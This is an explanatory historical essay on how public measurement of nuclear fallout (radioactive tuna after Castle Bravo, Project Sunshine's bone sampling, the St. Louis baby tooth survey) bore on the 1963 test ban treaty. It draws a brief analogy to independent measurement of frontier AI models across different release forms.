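# How Public Measurement of Nuclear Fallout Led to Limits on Testing, and What It Implies for Frontier AI

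## Fallout, model releases and who holds the data

Nuclear fallout is radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles on land, water and food. From 1954 onwards, scientists and citizens outside the weapons programmes measured it in fish, milk, wheat and children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The historical question is whether the measurements helped bring about the treaty, and the broader question is whether outside measurement of a harm spread thinly over a whole population can lead governments to limit a technology they want. The broader question now matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models also test them for safety and hold most of the records of how people use them.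 The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was in a comparable position in the early 1950s, when it ran the American tests, judged their safety and kept the data.

### From the fireball to the child

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter radioactive atoms, called fission products. Where these go depends on the height and size of the explosion. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Report on Project Gabriel* (1954), a classified study of the effects of fallout in a nuclear war, states that if the fireball stays clear of the ground, about 99% of the radioactivity rises with the mushroom cloud as very fine particles. If the fireball touches the ground, it also draws up soil and sand, and the report roughly estimates that 50% to 90% of the debris then falls within a few hundred miles.

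Rain forms mostly below about 20,000 feet. A small explosion leaves its cloud in that layer, where 0.04 inches of rain can wash out half of the radioactivity in the air it falls through. The cloud from an explosion above roughly 10 kilotons (the force of 10,000 tons of TNT) climbs higher. Debris in the lower atmosphere circles the globe in about 15 days, and half of it reaches the ground in about 20. Hydrogen bombs pushed debris into the stratosphere, from which it descends more slowly. In 1954 the AEC had almost no measurements of this descent and guessed that it might take several times as long.

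Fallout that lands on the ground stays in the top few inches of soil. Grass takes it up through the roots or, in the first months after a test, carries it on the leaves. Cows eat the grass, and the fallout passes into the milk that children drink.

Two fission products mattered most along this path. Strontium-90 loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years, and the body stores it in bones and teeth as if it were calcium. Plants, cows and people all pass on calcium more readily than strontium, however, so each step filters some of it out. The AEC put the reduction at a factor of two from soil to plant, six from the cow's feed to her milk and two from food to human bone. Americans got about three quarters of their calcium from milk and a quarter from plants. The ratio of strontium to calcium in bone, as a fraction of the ratio in soil, is therefore

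½ × (¼ × ½ + ¾ × ½ × ⅙) ≈ 0.09

or about a tenth. Chemists who measured ordinary, non-radioactive strontium in human bones found very roughly the same figure. By this arithmetic milk supplied three quarters of an American's calcium but only a third of the strontium, though the share was larger for a young child who ate little else.

Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in eight days, so it reaches people mainly through fresh milk, and it collects in the thyroid, a small gland in the neck. The AEC assumed that a cow passes 10% of the iodine she eats into her milk, that an infant drinks 5% of one cow's output, and that the infant's thyroid keeps 30% of the iodine the infant swallows. Together, these figures mean that 0.15% of the iodine the cow eats ends up in the infant's thyroid, which weighs a gram and a half. Each figure was uncertain, some by a factor of two. The AEC's first long-range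 study, by Nicholas Smith of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1949, singled out strontium-90 as by far the most hazardous product. The AEC paid attention to iodine only after British and American laboratories began to find it in human urine and animal thyroids.

### Units, permissible dose and the step from exposure to harm

A picocurie is the amount of a radioactive substance in which about two atoms decay each minute. Scientists report strontium-90 in picocuries per gram of calcium (pCi/g Ca) so they can compare milk, bones and teeth directly. Older papers use the term "micromicrocurie" for the picocurie, and the AEC's laboratories called one pCi/g Ca a "Sunshine Unit".

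A permissible dose is the amount of radiation that official standards allow, which is not necessarily a harmless amount. In 1954 the standard for strontium-90 allowed one microcurie in an adult skeleton, or 1,000 picocuries per gram of calcium (pCi/g Ca). Fallout looked trivial by this standard, because milk and cheese then contained 1 to 2 pCi/g Ca and the bones of stillborn babies in Chicago averaged 0.14.

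The scale itself rested on little evidence. The AEC had data on 78 people with radium in their bodies: 50 patients whose doctors had given them radium salts and 28 workers who had handled luminous dial paint. None of the 13 who carried 0.4 microcuries or less had symptoms after 18 to 30 years, and the lowest amount in anyone with cancer was 0.5 microcuries. Animal experiments suggested that strontium-90 was a tenth as dangerous as radium, so one microcurie of strontium seemed safe. But a group of 78 is too small to reveal a risk of, say, one cancer in 10,000 people, which would have meant 16,000 cancers among the 160 million Americans of the time.

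The danger was hard to see because the doses were tiny and nearly everyone received them. In November 1954 John Bugher, who directed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, told the commission's advisers that six hydrogen-bomb tests in the Pacific that spring had given everyone in the United States an estimated 1 rep to the thyroid (a rep is an old unit, close to a hundredth of a gray). *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) quotes the estimate from the record of that closed meeting. Any cancers would appear years later and look like other cancers, so no doctor could trace one to a test. When several explosions took place in a series, the AEC could not even match fallout far from the test site to a single one.

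A laboratory could establish exposure, which is how much of a hazard reaches people. Strontium-90 is a good marker of exposure because almost none of it occurs naturally, so finding it in a bone points to nuclear fission. Harm is the injury that exposure causes, and it has to be shown or estimated separately. The AEC recognized this difference when it listed the effects of radiation on people among the questions on which its bone sampling "sheds no light". Estimates of the harm from a given exposure have remained uncertain. According to Alvarez and Mangano, the US National Cancer Institute later estimated that the Nevada tests caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed before the age of 20, almost a nineteenfold range.

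### The AEC as tester, judge and keeper of the data

The AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine assessed the hazard of the bombs that other parts of the commission exploded, and the AEC's New York office collected fallout samples. The New York office's network had about a hundred stations in the United States and half as many abroad. At each station, a square foot of gummed paper lay face up on a metal stand until someone folded it and mailed it to New York.

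The results were patchy, and the AEC's scientists said so in their classified reports. Soil near Chicago held about five times as much strontium-90 as they had estimated from gummed paper there, although the estimates for pastures elsewhere were closer. After the Nevada tests of spring 1953, the AEC could account for only a quarter of the debris: 9% within 200 miles of the site, 3% in the rest of the country and most of the remainder elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. Close to the explosions, where doses were highest, the monitors' main job was to protect personnel, and the AEC called its data on short-range fallout "very incomplete". Outside scientists could not point out these gaps because they had no access to the data.

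Much of the secrecy had a military origin. *Political Fallout*, by the historian Higuchi, describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began secretly monitoring fallout around the world because it was a useful tracer for military intelligence and planning. Splitting the work into closed compartments also kept the possible harm out of public view.

A second pressure came from the AEC's duty to defend the tests. William Neuman, who directed an AEC-funded laboratory at the University of Rochester, wrote in a 1973 letter that political leaders had expected the Division of Biology and Medicine to supply a "biological justification" for other people's decisions, and that the strain "very nearly tore the Division apart". The letter is among the source notes to a 1990s presidential inquiry, which the US Department of Energy keeps online. Neuman was writing with hindsight, but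 he had spoken to Congress in 1959 on behalf of a panel of AEC-connected experts.

Fallout reached outsiders despite the secrecy. The same notes mention a researcher at Eastman Kodak in Rochester who, without needing anyone's permission, traced the materials in a batch of fogged film to Iowa and deduced that the air had carried radiation there after an explosion.

### Project Sunshine

In the summer of 1953 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, held a small conference to review the AEC's work on fallout. The participants estimated that the explosions so far had released several kilograms of strontium-90, probably enough for laboratories to detect it in samples from anywhere in the world, and they recommended a worldwide survey. The AEC called the survey Project Sunshine and classified its existence. According to notes at the Department of Energy, the first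 plan called for twelve human samples from each of six regions, half of them bones and half teeth, divided equally among children under 10, people aged 10 to 20 and older adults.

Three laboratories analysed the samples: one at the University of Chicago under the chemist Willard Libby, one at Columbia University under J. Laurence Kulp, and the AEC's own in New York. The Chicago laboratory's *Cumulative List, Chicago Sunshine Results* opens with stillborn and newborn babies. The first entry is a baby stillborn at 37 weeks in Chicago on 26 July 1953, whose bones the laboratory had reduced to ash.

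AEC staff used a cover story to get such material without revealing its purpose. Bugher sent it to the Rockefeller Foundation in December 1953 when he asked for help obtaining bones from South America. Project managers told some collectors that the study concerned natural radium, according to The New York Times' *In 1950's, U.S. Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995). Deseret News' *Skulduggery Used to Collect Human Tissue for Fallout Tests* recounts that in Utah the pretext for taking a stillborn baby's skeleton was natural radon, and that airmen gave urine for supposed "nutritional studies".

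At a secret meeting in January 1955, Libby, by then a member of the commission, complained of "great gaps" in the data, above all for children, and said that anyone who could do "a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country. By early 1957 the project had gathered more than 1,500 samples and analysed about 500 of them. Alvarez and Mangano write that many came from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. When the British press took up the story in 2001, Australia and Hong Kong opened inquiries. ABC News' *World Wakes Up to Horrific Scientific History* (2001) gives the figure as 1,500 cadavers, but the earlier account in The New York Times has 1,500 samples, and some bone came from amputations. The final total was probably higher. GAO's *Department of Energy*, a 1995 audit for Congress, covers 59 radiation studies, the largest of which obtained nearly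 9,000 human bone samples to trace fallout.

Kulp defended his group's part in a 1995 letter. He wrote that, as far as he could recall, all the human bone for the Columbia studies came legally from donated or unclaimed bodies or from amputations, and that taking some of the ash could "hardly be a moral, ethical or legal issue". Houston, one of his sources, placed no limits on the scientific use of unclaimed bodies, many of which were those of poor people. Kulp's defence is stronger against the charge of illegality than against the charge of deception.

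The secrecy also damaged the science. The AEC conceded in the Gabriel report that secrecy had limited the choice of samples from foreign countries. It is less clear what the secrecy protected. The presidential inquiry, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), found that public relations had been an express reason for keeping the tissue sampling secret. It had more trouble finding a national security reason in records from the time, and in 1995 the surviving participants struggled to reconstruct one.

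The project became public in 1956. In February 1957 Kulp's group published its results in the journal *Science* and concluded that the strontium-90 in human bones did not indicate an immediate health hazard. Readers could now check the exposure figures, but the transcript in which Libby spoke of body snatching did not come out until 1995. Kulp later claimed that Sunshine had supplied the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim is a reason not to assume that only outsiders' figures mattered.

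### Forms of model release and the questions for each case

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer can release it in several ways, which differ in what the developer can see and what outsiders can check.

Most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. The developer can log every conversation and can change or withdraw the model. Outsiders can question the model themselves but cannot see what happens to other users. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set by training. Outsiders can then study the model itself as closely as they like, but nobody can recall the copies, and nobody has a complete record of their use. A developer may also limit a model to chosen users, such as companies, government agencies or testers, and set the terms on which they may discuss it.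 In internal use, the developer's own staff work with an unreleased model, and outsiders may not know that there is a model to measure.

The same questions apply to every case, from radioactive tuna in Japan to AI models kept inside a laboratory. Who measured what? Who paid them, and who gave or refused them access? Did their figures establish exposure or harm? What changed afterwards, and would it have changed anyway? Funding and access are separate questions. Measurement is independent if the people doing it neither run the activity nor answer to those who do, so publicly funded measurement can be independent. For example, US Public Health Service grants partly funded the laboratory work for the survey of strontium-90 in children's teeth that began in St. Louis in 1958, but the teeth came from parents, who knew what they were for.

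## Japan, 1954: radioactive tuna after the Bravo test

Fallout first became a public issue in Japan. Scientists there, who had no access to the AEC's data, found it on a tuna boat in March 1954 and later in fish from a wide stretch of the Pacific. The fallout came from Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded on 1 March at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a United Nations trust territory under US control. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT), but the bomb produced 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents.

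The bomb exploded on a coral reef, and its fireball drew up some ten million tons of pulverized coral, which fell back coated with fission products. US officials blamed the fallout on a change in the wind. Thomas Kunkle and Byron Ristvet rejected that explanation in a 2013 history for the US Defense Department. They also noted that a 1952 hydrogen-bomb test had produced little fallout, which encouraged the planners to leave the people of nearby atolls in their homes.

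The *Lucky Dragon* (*Daigo Fukuryu Maru*), a tuna boat with 23 men aboard, was about 87 miles from Bikini and 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger zone. White ash fell on it from about three hours after the flash until noon, thickly enough for the men to leave footprints on the deck. Within about a week they had burns on their exposed skin. They reached their home port of Yaizu on 14 March, and two days later the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* broke the story.

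Merril Eisenbud, the head of the AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory, flew to Tokyo the following week. In *Contamination of the Fukuryu Maru and Associated Problems in Japan* (1954), he put the crew's external dose at about 70 roentgens but warned that the true figure might be 2, 10 or 100 times higher. Later research put the dose at 290 roentgens; the limit for AEC staff at the time was 3.9. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of liver disease that the radiation may have aggravated.

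### The ash and the design of the bomb

Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, took a radiation meter to the city's fish market when part of the boat's catch arrived there. An ordinary fish gave 20 or 30 counts per minute, but the *Lucky Dragon*'s tuna gave up to 2,000, and one reading reached 60,000. Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026), a magazine history, reports that Nishiwaki then asked the AEC which radioactive elements the ash contained, so that doctors could treat the crew, and never got an answer. The AEC knew, because the US Air Force had analysed material from the boat before Eisenbud arrived on 22 March, but he could not pass the results to the Japanese until 7 April.

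By then Japanese chemists had largely worked out the answer for themselves. At the University of Tokyo, Kenjiro Kimura's laboratory separated the ash into groups of elements and measured the radioactivity of each. About a dozen researchers worked through several days and nights and identified 27 radioactive substances within a month, according to *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments* (Okuaki, 2019). In his report, Eisenbud criticised other parts of the Japanese work. He wrote that the radiation counters were not calibrated, that the laboratories could not analyse the patients' urine, and that one group had inferred dangerous deposits in the men's bones from an experiment on a single mouse. On 6 April he wrote that two patients had absorbed only "medically insignificant" amounts of fission products, but by 8 May the AEC's medical staff, who by then also had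 blood counts, thought it "unwise to assume at this point that all will recover."

Uranium-237 in the ash revealed a military secret, the bomb's three-stage design. This isotope forms when a very fast neutron knocks another neutron out of ordinary uranium, and it loses half its radioactivity in about a week. On 26 March it still supplied about a fifth of the radioactivity in the ash. Later that year Nishiwaki gave the figures to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the wartime atomic bomb project. Rotblat deduced how Bravo's three stages worked: a fission bomb set off the fusion of hydrogen, and neutrons from the fusion then split the atoms of a surrounding uranium shell. A bomb that got much of its energy from splitting uranium had to be very dirty, though advocates of the hydrogen bomb had promoted it as cleaner than the bombs dropped on Japan. TIME's *The U-Bomb* drew a similar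 inference from the quantity of fission products.

The AEC had a military reason to keep the ash's composition secret, since a competent chemist could infer the bomb's design from it. But the ash was already in Japan, which had no atomic secrecy law, so withholding the analysis mainly delayed information that the crew's doctors wanted.

### Inspecting the catch

The market for tuna collapsed in the second half of March, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began checking imports from Japan. Japan's Ministry of Health and Welfare ordered tuna boats to land at one of five ports, where inspectors examined boats, crews and fish with Geiger counters. The US military lent five of the counters, and the Japanese found about five more. Eisenbud proposed that inspectors take every tenth fish, pass the probe over its skin and gills for about a minute, and then insert the probe into the mouth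 and the slit in the belly.

Inspectors rejected fish at 100 counts per minute. Accounts of the number's origin differ. According to Distillations, the FDA set it for imports and the AEC urged Japan to adopt it for consistency. According to a State Department telegram of 10 April 1954, Eisenbud suggested not exporting fish that read 100 counts above the natural background, but Eisenbud wrote that he had told the Japanese he could not propose a realistic limit without more study. None of these accounts traces the number to a calculation of the dose a person would receive from eating the fish.

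The inspectors do not seem to have applied the limit uniformly either. According to the telegram, they were not subtracting the background, which was 60 counts in the US embassy that morning. Most descriptions put the probe 10 centimetres from the fish, but one quoted in Aoyama (2014) puts it at 1 to 2 centimetres, where the same fish would give a much higher reading.

Seven of the 235 ships that returned between 20 March and 5 April were radioactive, and their catches measured between 40 and 155 counts. Eisenbud arranged to fly to two ports to see such fish himself, but one boat left before he could set out and the other went to sea to dump its catch. He went home believing that no significantly contaminated tuna had reached Japan except on the *Lucky Dragon*, although he expected rigorous inspection to find low levels of radioactivity on the skin.

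The inspections went on for most of the year, and inspectors kept finding contaminated fish. At the five ports, they checked 71,179 tons of fish from 2,152 boats. They discarded fish from 11% of the boats, but only 358 tons, or 0.5% of what they inspected. Distillations gives a higher total of around a million pounds, or roughly 450 metric tons. Of the discarded fish, 64% gave between 100 and 500 counts, 19% between 500 and 1,000, and most of the rest between 1,000 and 3,000.

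These counts measured exposure only crudely. The Japan Health Insurance Association later estimated doses for the crews of other boats. It calculated that someone who ate 300 grams of flesh a day for 30 days from fish reading 1,000 counts, ten times the limit, would have received about 0.04 millisieverts. Eating the same weight of liver, stomach and other organs would have given 1.1 millisieverts. Most people receive 2 or 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources. The estimates cover only radioactive zinc and strontium, but they suggest the limit was very cautious for anyone who ate just the flesh.

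### The voyage of the *Shunkotsu Maru*

On 24 March the US embassy announced that ocean currents would make the radioactivity harmless within a few miles of the test area and undetectable within 500. A week later the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, denied that any fish other than the *Lucky Dragon*'s had been contaminated. Japan's Fisheries Agency sent a survey ship, the *Shunkotsu Maru*, to find out. It left Tokyo on 15 May with 22 scientists and nine journalists and returned on 4 July.

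The embassy had been wrong about the sea. *On the Distribution of Radioactivity in the Sea around Bikini Atoll* (Miyake, Sugiura and Kameda, 1955) reported a maximum of 7,025 counts per minute per litre of seawater 570 kilometres (about 350 miles) west of Bikini, and detectable radioactivity as far as 2,000 kilometres away. A current had carried the material west in a band rather than spreading it evenly. Plankton took it up and were far more radioactive than the fish. In tuna, it collected in the internal organs and around the gills, with very little in the flesh.

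Other findings were reassuring. The water south of Bikini was clean, and the highest radiation the expedition encountered was about 1% of the danger limit. Some of those aboard ate radioactive fish, and some of the scientists scoffed at the "overnervous dumping" in Japanese ports. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Japanese Expedition to the Pacific Proving Grounds Area* (1954), an internal note, records that its director of biology and medicine found the press reports temperate and consistent with the data already available. Those reports included findings that contradicted the AEC chairman's public statement.

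In the same month, a California cannery found three radioactive tuna among its imports from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. Radioactive fish also kept arriving in Japan. On 21 July, The Press' *Radioactive Fish In Japan* (1954) reported tuna in Tokyo with up to 3,140 counts. The fish came from the Caroline Islands, west of Bikini, and the find puzzled officials who had concluded from the ship's report that the danger was over.

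### From a strict limit to no inspection

Higuchi argues that strict inspections made the panic worse. Japanese authorities, with the support of the US government and the tuna industry, applied the most stringent standard to reassure consumers. Inspectors therefore found more contaminated fish, which alarmed the public further. The figures fit his argument, since nearly two thirds of the discarded fish would have passed at a limit of 500 counts. But the strict limit cannot explain the whole crisis. The rest of the discarded fish exceeded even 500 counts, and the market had collapsed when the crew's illness became known, before the port inspections were well under way.

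According to Higuchi, officials then used the idea of a permissible dose to calm the public. They did so at a scientific conference in Tokyo in November 1954, where six of the seven American delegates came from the AEC. Walter Claus, one of the Americans, said that fish giving up to 500 counts at 10 centimetres were not dangerous to eat, because a person could safely take in at one meal the radioactivity allowed over several weeks or months. According to the press report *Japanese, US Scientists Discuss Radiobiology*, Eisenbud also suggested that existing standards might be a thousand times stricter than health required, though he wanted more data before changing them. When the Japanese asked about damage to later generations, the Americans said they lacked the data to set a limit.

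The AEC had already taken a similar approach to rain. From 14 May, radioactive rain fell across Japan, and the highest reading was 18,500 becquerels per litre, or half a microcurie. The AEC announced that 5 microcuries per litre was permissible. That was ten times the highest reading and, according to Distillations, 50,000 times the level the AEC's own scientific advisers recommended.

At the end of December the Japanese government announced that fish no longer needed monitoring under the new standards, and it told local authorities to stop. Sales recovered. The low radioactivity in the flesh was a good reason to raise the limit, but ending inspections was harder to justify, because many of the discarded fish had exceeded the higher limit too. Without inspections, nobody could check whether fish were still exceeding it.

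### Thirty million signatures and five more explosions

Truthout's *How Japan Learned About Nuclear Safety* describes how a group of housewives in Tokyo's Suginami ward began a petition against hydrogen bombs in May 1954, carrying it in their shopping baskets. By August 1955 the campaign had collected more than 30 million signatures, from over a third of the population. Housewives joined partly because they feared for their families' food and partly because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many Japanese had learned in detail about the effects of those bombings only after the occupation and its censorship ended in 1952. Kuboyama's death added to the public anger.

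The Japanese government moved more slowly. On 9 April 1954 the foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, said publicly that Japan would not ask the United States to stop the tests, which he called indispensable to the security of the democratic nations. By October his ministry was asking the United States to move the tests as far away as possible or, failing that, to make them smaller. In a State Department telegram of 20 May, the US ambassador, John Allison, blamed the crisis on a small group of Japanese scientists and doctors, many of them "fuzzy-minded leftists, pacifists, neutralists".

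Abroad, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. Rotblat told the philosopher Bertrand Russell what he had inferred from the ash, and Russell broadcast a warning on the BBC that Christmas. In 1955 Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto against the new weapons. The uproar also helped bring about a UN committee on radiation.

The United States continued the tests anyway. Its Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium on 30 April because they believed that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union would use a pause to catch up. The Defense Nuclear Agency lists five more explosions in the series between 27 March and 14 May, with a combined yield of about 33 megatons, more than twice Bravo's. The United States enlarged the danger zone tenfold, which closed more of the ocean to Japanese fishermen. In January 1955 it paid Japan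 $2 million without admitting liability.

### The people nearest the explosion

Many other tuna boats had sailed through fallout, but their crews got far less attention than the *Lucky Dragon*'s. The chapter *Tuna Fisheries and Thermonuclear Tests, 1954–1963* describes the other crews as invisible in the mainstream anti-nuclear movement, which had grown out of concern about a danger to consumers.

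The Marshall Islanders fared worse. Fallout covered Rongelap, 110 miles from the explosion, and nearby atolls. The United States evacuated 236 people from these atolls, but not until two days later. On 20 April the islanders' representatives petitioned the United Nations for an end to the tests or, if that was impossible, for precautions, safety instruction and compensation. The United States replied that these suggestions were "eminently reasonable" and that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' health.

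The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might be responsible for up to 1.6% of all cancers among Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970, but for 55% among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae, according to a press account at the National Security Archive. Japanese consumers received tiny doses by comparison, but they had laboratories, newspapers and a government that could press a claim. The islanders were governed by the United States, which had exposed them, and those harmed by Bravo received no compensation until the mid-1960s. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957, when the atoll was still seriously contaminated. In 1985 more than 300 of them left again, aboard the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*.

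## St. Louis, 1958–1970: strontium-90 in children's teeth

The Japanese inspectors measured radioactivity in fish rather than in the people who ate it. Project Sunshine measured it in the bones of the dead, which were scarce and which its collectors sometimes obtained under false pretences. In *An International Milk Teeth Radiation Census*, a short article in *Nature*, the biochemist Herman Kalckar (1958) suggested using baby teeth, which children shed naturally. He asked the official health agencies of every nation to collect the teeth on a large scale, record the children's ages and measure the radioactivity.

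*Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy*, a history in The Appendix based on the archive of the survey that followed, notes that Kalckar began by declining to give any opinion on the weapons programmes. Children lose their front teeth at about seven, so the teeth falling out in 1958 had formed around 1951, before the first hydrogen bombs. He argued that these teeth could provide a baseline for later years, but only if someone collected them before families threw them away.

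### The Committee for Nuclear Information

The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information took up the idea within months. The committee had formed that spring, and according to the Missouri Encyclopedia its 185 charter members included 93 women, 36 doctors and 12 members of the clergy. Its leaders included Edna Gellhorn, a former president of the city's League of Women Voters, and two scientists at Washington University, the physicist Edward Condon and the biologist Barry Commoner.

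In 1957 Condon and Commoner had helped the chemist Linus Pauling draft a petition against weapons tests, which more than 9,000 scientists signed. A month later Commoner wrote to Pauling that he wanted a local group to give the public the facts about fallout so that "people can decide for themselves" what the policy should be. Scientists would explain what fallout was and how much people absorbed, and citizens would judge whether the tests were worth the risk. The committee published a journal, *Nuclear Information*, and sent speakers to clubs and churches.

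The committee's neutrality is open to question. Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*, a library history, states that the committee never took an official position on testing, although many members openly opposed it. But a list of press cuttings in Friedlander's *CNI & the Baby Tooth Survey*, a page by the son of one of the committee's scientists, includes the local headline "CNI urges abandonment of nuclear race" from August 1962. Alvarez and Mangano write approvingly that the survey deliberately combined research with a political movement. The committee was independent of the people who ran the tests, but many of its members wanted the tests to stop, so it matters that others could check its numbers.

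St. Louis also had reason to worry, because its milk had the most strontium-90 of the five cities the US Public Health Service tested. The Service said that drinking such milk for a lifetime would bring a person to only about a quarter of the safe limit, but many scientists disputed that there was a safe limit.

### Collecting and sorting the teeth

The survey began in December 1958 under Louise Reiss, a physician at the city's health department. Volunteers, mostly women, distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and children's television programmes promoted the collection. Each child who sent in a tooth received a badge that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from about 1960, reports that a spring drive that year brought in 10,000 teeth in one month. By 1970 the survey had collected about 320,000 teeth.

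Volunteers put each tooth in a numbered envelope and clipped it to the form, which served as a file card. They telephoned the family if any information was missing. A volunteer dentist then noted the state of the root and any cavities or fillings. The work was not always careful. One dentist complained that three boxes of cards were bent, upside down or back to front.

The survey sorted the teeth by type, the child's month and year of birth, place, and whether the child was breastfed or bottle-fed. These details mattered because strontium in milk changed from year to year and different teeth form at different ages. A laboratory then crushed matching teeth together, treated the powder to remove decay and fillings, and measured its strontium-90 and calcium.

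The survey had to pool teeth because each one contained so little strontium-90. At 0.2 pCi/g Ca, a typical level for children born in the early 1950s, the strontium-90 in a gram of calcium produces about one radioactive decay every two minutes, and a baby tooth contains less than a gram of calcium. Pooling made the averages more reliable but lost the link between a measurement and a particular child, so the survey could show how exposure had changed across a city, but not whether the children with the most strontium later became ill.

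Most of the money came from the federal government. The National Institute of Dental Research gave Washington University's dental school a five-year grant of $197,454 for a laboratory. The institute was part of the Public Health Service, which had already reassured the public about the hazard the laboratory would study. The Danforth Foundation and a local leukaemia charity also contributed.

The committee sent its pooled samples to Isotopes Incorporated, a commercial laboratory in New Jersey, until the university's laboratory started work in 1961. The university's radiation counter had a shield made with steel plates from a First World War battleship, presumably because steel made before 1945 contains no fallout.

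### From milk to tooth

Bone constantly replaces its minerals, so a bone sample mixes the diets of many years. The crown of a tooth, the part above the gum, takes in calcium and strontium only while it is forming. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, calls the finished crown "a permanent record". Harold Rosenthal, a biochemist at the dental school, led the laboratory work and found that a simple equation described the results:

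strontium-90 in the tooth = K × strontium-90 in milk

Both amounts are in pCi/g Ca, and K is a constant for each type of tooth. For the front baby teeth, or incisors, of bottle-fed children, Rosenthal's estimates give

K = (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 1.0 × 0.8) = 0.092 + 0.544 ≈ 0.64

The first bracket covers the 32% of the crown's calcium that arrives before birth. Rosenthal put the strontium level in the mother's whole diet at 1.6 times the level in milk, because she also eats cereals and vegetables, which contain more strontium per gram of calcium. Her body and the placenta pass on calcium much more readily than strontium, so the ratio of strontium to calcium in the fetus is only 0.18 times the ratio in her food. Rosenthal derived this figure from fetal jawbones, whose strontium level was 0.28 times that of milk six months earlier (0.28 divided by 1.6 is about 0.18). Tooth buds and jawbones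 from the same fetuses had almost identical levels.

The second bracket covers the 68% that arrives after birth. A bottle-fed baby eats little except milk, so the diet factor is 1.0. Very young babies hardly filter out strontium, but by the end of the first year they probably filter out more than half, so Rosenthal chose 0.8 as a value in between. By this calculation, about 85% of the strontium in an incisor comes from the milk the baby drinks and the rest from the mother.

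The measured value of K for incisors was 0.63. Milk in St. Louis peaked at an average of 20 pCi/g Ca in the first half of 1964. Multiplying that by K gives a predicted peak of 12.6 for incisors, but the highest average Rosenthal measured was 10.6. One likely reason for the difference is that a crown forms over many months, which averages out a short peak in the milk. The prediction was closer for the second baby molar, which forms almost entirely after birth. Its K was 0.77, which gives a predicted peak of 15.4, and the measured peak was 14.6.

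These comparisons are weaker evidence for the biology than they look, because Rosenthal had some freedom in choosing the 0.8, but the same choice gives the right K for both incisors and molars. For a permanent tooth, the first bicuspid, his estimates for older children predict a level 0.42 times that of milk, and he measured 0.37. Rytömaa's Finnish study of baby teeth provides a separate check, listing ratios from Rosenthal's earlier papers of 0.59 for incisors and 0.77 for second molars.

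The equation also works backwards, so a tooth can be used to estimate how much strontium was in milk that nobody tested at the time. Reiss found 0.588 pCi/g Ca in the incisors of bottle-fed children born in late 1954. Dividing by 0.63 gives about 0.9 pCi/g Ca for their milk, close to the 1 to 2 pCi/g Ca that the AEC reported for milk and cheese in that period, so on this point the outside measurements supported the official ones.

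### The results in order of publication

Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Her article, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, drew on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in the second half of 1954 contained 0.588 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, about three times the 0.188 found in those born in the second half of 1951. Her main conclusion was that researchers could monitor a population by testing teeth instead of collecting bones from the dead, because teeth and bones that formed under the same conditions took up strontium and calcium in the same ratio.

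In 1963 Rosenthal reported a sevenfold rise in strontium-90 between children born in 1951 and those born in 1957. His later figures suggest a steeper rise, with 2.79 pCi/g Ca in the incisors of St. Louis children born in 1957, about 15 times the level Reiss reported for late 1951. The Missouri Encyclopedia mentions a 1963 announcement of a thirtyfold rise since 1951, which is hard to reconcile with the sevenfold rise Rosenthal published that year.

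The largest figures were published after the treaty. In 1969 Rosenthal reported that strontium-90 levels were 20 to 80 times higher in children born in 1963 than in those born in 1950. Other accounts say 50 or 100 times. The multiples vary so much partly because the starting level was close to zero, where small differences change the result greatly. The measured level is more informative. At its peak of 10.6 pCi/g Ca, the strontium in incisors was about 1% of the amount that the 1954 standard allowed in an adult's skeleton, so someone who trusted that standard could accept all of the survey's results and still see no danger.

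Children's teeth from other places show that exposure to strontium-90 reached well beyond one city with unusually contaminated milk. Compared with incisors from St. Louis children born in 1957, those from east Texas and New Orleans contained 23% more strontium-90, those from Toronto 30% less, and those from California 45% less. Two samples from Japanese children born in 1956, two years after Bravo, were close to the Californian level. Some of these averages rest on only a few samples.

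### The fifty-fold rise and President Kennedy

Contrary to a popular story, the survey could not have persuaded President Kennedy to ban the tests by finding 50 times as much strontium-90 in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* gives this figure and then describes how information from the survey reached the White House. FAS's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a scientists' newsletter, records that the treaty was initialled on 25 July 1963, signed on 5 August, and approved by the Senate by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. Children born in 1963 were then babies or not yet born, and would not lose their front teeth until about 1969 or 1970.

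President Eisenhower's temporary halt to testing began in the autumn of 1958, before the survey started, although the Missouri Encyclopedia also suggests that the survey probably contributed to it.

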